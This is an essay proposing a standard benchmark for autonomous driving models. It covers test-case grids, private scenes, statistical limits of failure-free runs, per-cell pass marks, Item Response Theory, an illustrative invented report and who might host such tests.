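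Training data is harder to declare because companies treat it as a trade secret. On AlpaSim's PAI-AV track, NVIDIA makes a reasonable compromise by letting teams use private data if they have the right to it and describe it in general terms. A standard would need slightly more, such as a list of the countries, weather conditions and simulators in the training data. But it can't require a full account of the data used to train a large pretrained model. Gerstenecker and colleagues allow outside pretraining in Fail2Drive because nobody could realistically trace it.

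### The grid of test cases

The host sorts its test cases by conditions, country and hazard. Suppose it chooses

- four conditions: clear day, night, heavy rain and fog
- three countries
- four hazards: a crossing pedestrian, a vehicle cutting in, a blocked lane and a turn at a junction

This makes 4 × 3 × 4, or 48 cells. A model takes only the cells inside its declared domain.

*WZPlanner* (2026), a paper on driving through roadworks, uses a small grid of this kind. It runs 76 CARLA scenarios on a clear day, a foggy evening and a stormy night, for a total of 228 routes, and reports results for each condition and overall. Because the scenarios are the same in each condition, a lower score in fog can't be due to harder roads. Separate results are useful because weather can affect which kind of failure is most common, as *Safe2Drive* (2026) found when it tested models on 100 scenarios.

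Each cell also needs a minimum number of cases. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes full coverage as at least one safe result in each unit of the scenario space. This criterion is useful for finding gaps in a test but far too weak as a pass mark, since a model that fails half the time would pass a cell with only one case half the time. A minimum of 100 cases per cell would give reasonably useful estimates of the failure rate.

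Each case would have three drives through the same scene: one with a familiar hazard, one with an unfamiliar version of it, and one with no hazard. The first two would work like Fail2Drive's pairs. Makers train on different data, so the host would have to define "familiar" by publishing development scenes with the familiar hazards, which would give every maker the chance to train on them.

The drive with no hazard catches models that brake for everything. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), a test using road scenes from Bangladesh, has too few hazard-free images. Of its 500 images, 445 contain a hazard, so always answering "hazard" is right 89.0% of the time. The three VLMs it tested were right 88.0–89.2% of the time. *LANTERN* (2026) avoids this imbalance in closed-loop driving with 120 pairs of matching routes, one with a hazard and one without.

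With 48 cells, 100 cases per cell and three drives per case, a full test has 14,400 drives. At the 0.46 seconds per simulated step that *FlashDrive* reports, a 20-second drive takes about a minute and a half. The full test would take 15 days on one machine, or less than a day on 20. Building the scenes would probably cost more than running the drives. The grid needs 4,800 scenes, and AlpaSim has about 900 ready-made ones, according to NVIDIA's *Which simulation tools for autonomous driving include hundreds of pre-built challenging scenarios* (2026).

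### Private scenes and fixed rules

Developers would submit a program, as they do for AlpaSim, and never see the test scenes. The scoring details also need to stay hidden. You et al. give a model the instruction, the camera images and the car's own state, but keep the target, the reference path and the deadline in a separate private file.

The host would replace perhaps a third of the scenes each year and publish the ones it retires. The remaining two-thirds would allow results to be compared from one year to the next. Outsiders could check the published scenes for mistakes, which are likely, as AlpaSim's scoring error showed. After a correction, the host should keep the earlier standings available for comparison, as NVIDIA did.

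The rules must also cover failed runs. *WZPlanner* counts a run as a result even if the car gets stuck, leaves its route or crashes. If the simulator breaks down, the researchers repeat the run with the same settings and random seed. They never exclude a route because of how a model drove.

### Computing limits and reasoning tests

AlpaSim gives every model the same memory limit and target planning rate. This suits a research contest, but a car maker should have to run its model on the computer it intends to put in the vehicle. If a plan arrives late, the simulated car should continue with its previous plan. The benchmark host should report the share of late plans, because an average planning time can hide occasional long delays.

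Tests of reasoning should apply only to models that write out their reasoning. They would measure whether the model's claims about the scene are true, whether its path matches its stated decision, and whether changing that decision affects the path. The results should stay separate from the driving score, because a clear explanation doesn't compensate for a collision. NVIDIA already separates the two, using its *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026) for written reasoning about rare situations and AlpaSim for driving.

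### What a run without failures proves

If a model fails in a share p of cases, the probability that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

A model with no failures in 100 cases could therefore still have a failure rate of 3%. For Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/220, or 1.4% per route. The routes total about 33 km, so a run with no crashes shows only that the model probably crashes less than once per 11 km of such driving.

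This is a tiny distance by road-safety standards. On American roads, where there is roughly one death per 80 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Showing a clear improvement requires many more miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites an example from the research organisation RAND, in which a fleet with a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers in 2013 would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show that it was safer.

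ISO 21448 uses the same reasoning to set a test distance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the formula

distance = −ln(α) / A

where A is the highest acceptable rate of hazardous events and α is the accepted risk of passing a system that is no better than A. With α at 5%, the distance is 3/A. The paper adds that the test must cover the relevant hazards well enough, and that the maker can't extend a failed test until the numbers improve. It has to fix the system and start again. For the same reason, a standard should set the number of cases in advance.

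The formulas also assume independent cases. Bench2Drive has five routes for each of 44 kinds of situation. If a model always passed or failed all five routes for a situation together, there would be only 44 independent results, and a perfect run would give a bound of 6.8% instead of 1.4%. Repeating a route adds even less information. CARLA's own challenge gets its 100 drives from ten routes by running each one five times in each of two weather conditions. *Position* (2026) makes the same criticism of AI benchmarks in general, arguing that adding similar tasks doesn't make a ranking more stable.

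### Why the result isn't a crash rate

As with Bench2Drive's scores, a tester can turn the results into a failure rate for real roads only by knowing how often each hazard occurs there. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give the formula

θ = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θₙwₙ

where θ₁ is the failure rate in the first cell and w₁ is the share of real situations that belong to it.

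Suppose a model fails 1% of pedestrian cases on clear days and 10% in fog. A test with equal numbers of clear and foggy cases gives an average failure rate of 5.5%. The rate would be about 1.1% in a town where one encounter in 100 happens in fog, and 2.8% in a town where one in five does. These are rates per encounter, so calculating a crash rate per kilometre would also require the number of encounters per kilometre.

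Nobody has reliable values for all the weights, which reflect how often each scenario occurs in real driving, and they change when a city builds or digs up a road. The weights also help a maker decide which faults to fix first. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Without the weights, a scenario test can lead a maker to spend months on such a rare fault while a more common one remains.

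*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that a company can easily collect miles on empty roads, and that those miles are weak evidence of how its cars drive in heavy traffic. According to *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), even 10 million perfect simulated runs can be too few to show that the worst crashes are rare enough, because their acceptable rate is extremely low.

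### Averages and pass marks

A model that succeeds in 98% of cases in 47 cells and 20% in the 48th averages 96.4%. It would rank above a model that succeeds in 96% of cases in every cell, even if the weak cell were pedestrians in fog.

*Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows a similar contrast in real results. Seven driving models averaged 88.8 out of 100 in reconstructed scenes and 47.4 after the researchers added pedestrians who moved dangerously. The models' scores for staying on the road hardly changed, so a test that weighted those scores heavily would have missed most of the problem.

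The mix of cases can also decide which model comes first. The success rates below are invented.

| Model | Clear day (%) | Fog (%) | Average with 20% fog (%) | Average with 50% fog (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| B | 88 | 80 | 86.4 | 84.0 |

A minimum score in every cell avoids both problems, but it has to allow for chance. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing all 100 cases in a cell, and practically no chance of doing so in all 48 cells. If the standard allowed up to five failures per cell, the same model would pass all 48 about 97% of the time. A model with a true failure rate of 10% in one cell would pass that cell about 6% of the time.

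The minimum is still crude. Under this rule, a model with a 2% failure rate everywhere would fail at least one of the 48 cells about half the time. More cases per cell would reduce such errors, but testing would cost more.

### Item Response Theory

KE:SAI is exploring Item Response Theory (IRT) for driving benchmarks because simple averages ignore how difficult each task is. Researchers developed IRT for human exams. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, gives a common version:

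P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the test case's difficulty, and a is the case's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. In Zhao and colleagues' formula, θ is instead a failure rate.

Suppose model A was tested only on clear-day cases of difficulty −1 and succeeded in 90% of them, while model B was tested only on fog cases of difficulty 1.5 and succeeded in 60%. If a is 1 for all cases, the formula gives A an ability of 1.2 and B an ability of 1.9. It predicts that A would succeed in 42% of the fog cases and B in 95% of the clear-day cases. B therefore ranks higher, even though its success rate was lower.

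Item response theory (IRT) would help when makers declare different domains. But the difficulty of each case has to be estimated from other models, and enough of those must have been tested on both sets of cases. Kang simulated ten driving systems in six environments, with 40% of the combinations missing. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.92 for simple averages and 1.00 for IRT. This overstates IRT's advantage, because Kang generated the data with the IRT formula. In another simulation, where every system took every test, averages and IRT did equally well.

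IRT also doesn't reveal weak cells. If two models take the same cases and every case has the same discrimination, they get the same ability score whenever they have the same number of successes, even if one model's failures are scattered and the other's all involve pedestrians in fog. One ability score may not be enough either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors to explain most of the differences among the models.

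Most driving comparisons also include fewer than ten models, which may be too few to rank them reliably. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings when there are few models or their abilities are unusually distributed.

It is probably best to use minimum scores to decide whether a model passes, and IRT only to rank the models that pass. Either way, the host should publish the results for every cell. Someone still has to choose the cells and the minimum scores, because no statistical method can do that. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* says of AI measurement generally that "the choices themselves remain human judgments".

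### A sample report

The model and all results in this example are invented. Model K's domain covers three conditions, two countries and four hazards, so it needs 24 cells (3 × 2 × 4).

- **Domain:** city streets in Germany and the UK, up to 50 km/h, on clear days, at night and in heavy rain; fog excluded
- **Sensors:** seven cameras, no lidar or radar
- **Training data:** recordings from Germany, France and the US, none from the UK
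- **Computing:** 14 GiB of memory on the vehicle's own computer; 0.2% of plans late
- **Driving result:** 22 of 24 cells passed; 96.4% average success with unfamiliar hazards
- **Reasoning:** claims about the scene accurate in 81 of 100 sampled outputs; path matched the stated decision in 77

The table shows six of the cells. A cell passes if each of its three numbers is five or less.

| Cell | Failures, familiar hazard (of 100) | Failures, unfamiliar hazard (of 100) | Needless stops, no hazard (of 100) | Result |
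|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, clear day, pedestrian | 0 | 2 | 1 | Pass |
| Germany, heavy rain, pedestrian | 2 | 5 | 3 | Pass |
| Germany, heavy rain, blocked lane | 1 | 3 | 14 | Fail |
| UK, clear day, pedestrian | 1 | 3 | 1 | Pass |
| UK, heavy rain, pedestrian | 3 | 11 | 4 | Fail |
| UK, night, turn at a junction | 2 | 4 | 0 | Pass |

A British regulator could exclude heavy rain from the approved domain or require another test after retraining. The true failure rate for unfamiliar pedestrian hazards in British rain could be between about 6% and 19%, and even the lower figure is worrying. A German regulator shouldn't be too reassured by the pass in the matching German cell, because five failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 10%, and the difference between five and 11 failures could be chance.

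A taxi company could see that Model K tends to stop for no reason in the rain, which would annoy passengers and might cause rear-end collisions. It could also compare Model K with a competitor in any cells where both had been tested. The results don't cover fog or estimate how many crashes a fleet would have in a year. The 77 matching paths are a reason not to treat the model's text as a reliable record of why it acted.

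### Objections

**Developers would try to tune their models to a fixed test**, as they have already trained on NAVSIM's score and Waymo's ratings. Keeping the scenes private, replacing them yearly and limiting attempts would make it harder to learn particular cases. Developers could still train on the published types of hazard, but that can be useful. ReCogDrive, one of the models in *ReactBench-AD*, braked much better for hazards after a short round of extra training on edited scenes. The improvement carried over to new kinds of object and to fully real scenes, with almost no loss in ordinary driving. Developers might still neglect hazards outside the grid, so the host would have to add new ones regularly.

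One objection to a common standard is that sensors and operating domains differ too much for a fair comparison. CARLA's challenge deals with part of this by having separate tracks for models with and without a map. A driving standard could likewise separate camera-only models from models with lidar, and compare makers only in the categories they share. A benchmark host can also render a reconstructed scene from each car's camera positions. Rendering realistic data is much harder for radar, and for lidar in heavy rain or fog, so the objection remains strong for cars that carry extra sensors to cope with bad weather.

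Another strong objection is that firms won't submit their systems. A poor result could reduce a car maker's sales but would do little harm to a research group. Letting firms submit a sealed program protects their trade secrets but not their reputations. Some would take part if regulators, insurers or large buyers required a result. Without such a requirement, the published results would mostly come from firms that expected to do well.

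A standard that uses simulation would need evidence that simulated results are close to those on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose checking this by running comparable situations on the road and in simulation. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road situations (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data support only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails and needs improvement.

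This method could work for near misses but would be of little use for severe crashes, because a small road sample will usually contain none. A standard based on simulation can therefore rule out bad models more convincingly than it can prove that a good one is safe on the road.

Each country's cells can use its own traffic law, and its authorities can write the scoring rules, so no one country's rules would have to dominate. A maker that wants approval in Japan would then have to pass the Japanese cells, however well it did in Germany. But somebody has to pay for local recordings, so wealthy countries would probably get good coverage first. AlpaSim's ten countries are all in Europe, North America, and East and Southeast Asia, with none in Africa, South America or South Asia. *BD-HazardVLM* shows that researchers can build tests elsewhere, although its images can only be used to ask models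 questions, not to simulate a drive.

### Who could run it

The table compares five kinds of host.

| Host | Independence | Data | Authority | Existing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic consortium | Fairly high, but often relies on company data and computers | Limited | None | NAVSIM, Bench2Drive |
| Chip maker | Low if it sells to the firms it tests | Very large | Commercial influence | AlpaSim, Halos SAFE |
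| Regulator | High in principle; may favour national industry | Can demand it from makers | Legal | UN rules, China's draft tests |
| Consumer tester | High | Limited to cars it can obtain | Public reputation | Consumer Reports' "vision test" survey |
| Insurer or broker | Mixed | Claims and driving records | Price and availability of cover | Lockton and Nexar framework |

Universities can produce tests that other researchers adopt. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang et al., 2024) came entirely from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and research groups in many countries now use it. But research grants rarely pay for maintaining thousands of private scenes for ten years.

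Academic organisers and the chip maker NVIDIA run AlpaSim. Teams from the host organisations can't win prizes. This is a sensible precaution for a competition, but a safety standard would need stronger safeguards because NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the products under test.

A regulator could require firms to take part in a shared test. China is closest to doing so, with its draft traffic-rule test and its guidance on end-to-end models. The proposed amendments to the UN rules could also allow for a shared test.

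A consumer tester can buy a car and publish what it finds without the maker's permission. But it usually can't take the driving model out of the car and run it through 14,400 simulated drives. It could test a few dozen cases on a track, which would be a useful check on the simulator but would cover far too little of the grid.

The insurance proposal comes from Lockton, an insurance broker, and Nexar, a company that collects driving data from a network of cameras. In June 2026 they announced a framework to judge whether an automated vehicle performs below, at or above human level in comparable conditions. According to Nexar (2026), the framework has two initial parts. The Nexar Risk Index rates the risk of an operating area based on its geography, conditions and driving context. Nexar Apex lets companies test their systems on rare real-world events that match the places where they operate.

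The Risk Index could help supply the missing weights in Zhao and colleagues' formula. Nexar says it has 10 billion miles of driving data, including 60 million safety-critical events, and cameras that cover 94% of US roads. That might be enough to estimate how often many hazards occur in the US, though it would be little help for Germany or Japan.

Nexar's claim to independence is less convincing. Its chief business officer says nobody with a stake in the outcome built the standard, but the same press release lists Waymo, Lyft and NVIDIA among Nexar's clients. Lockton also has a commercial interest in a market for insuring automated vehicles. The companies describe the framework as an open reference, but their announcement gives no pass mark, number of cases or scoring formula, so outsiders can't yet tell whether two makers would take the same test.

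Dividing the work would avoid some of these conflicts. Academic groups could design the cases and publish the scoring program, while a public authority held the private test scenes and set the minimum scores. Data companies and insurers could estimate how often each hazard occurs, and any chip maker could supply computers without seeing the scenes. The authority would need money for new scenes every year and the legal power to require a result before approval.
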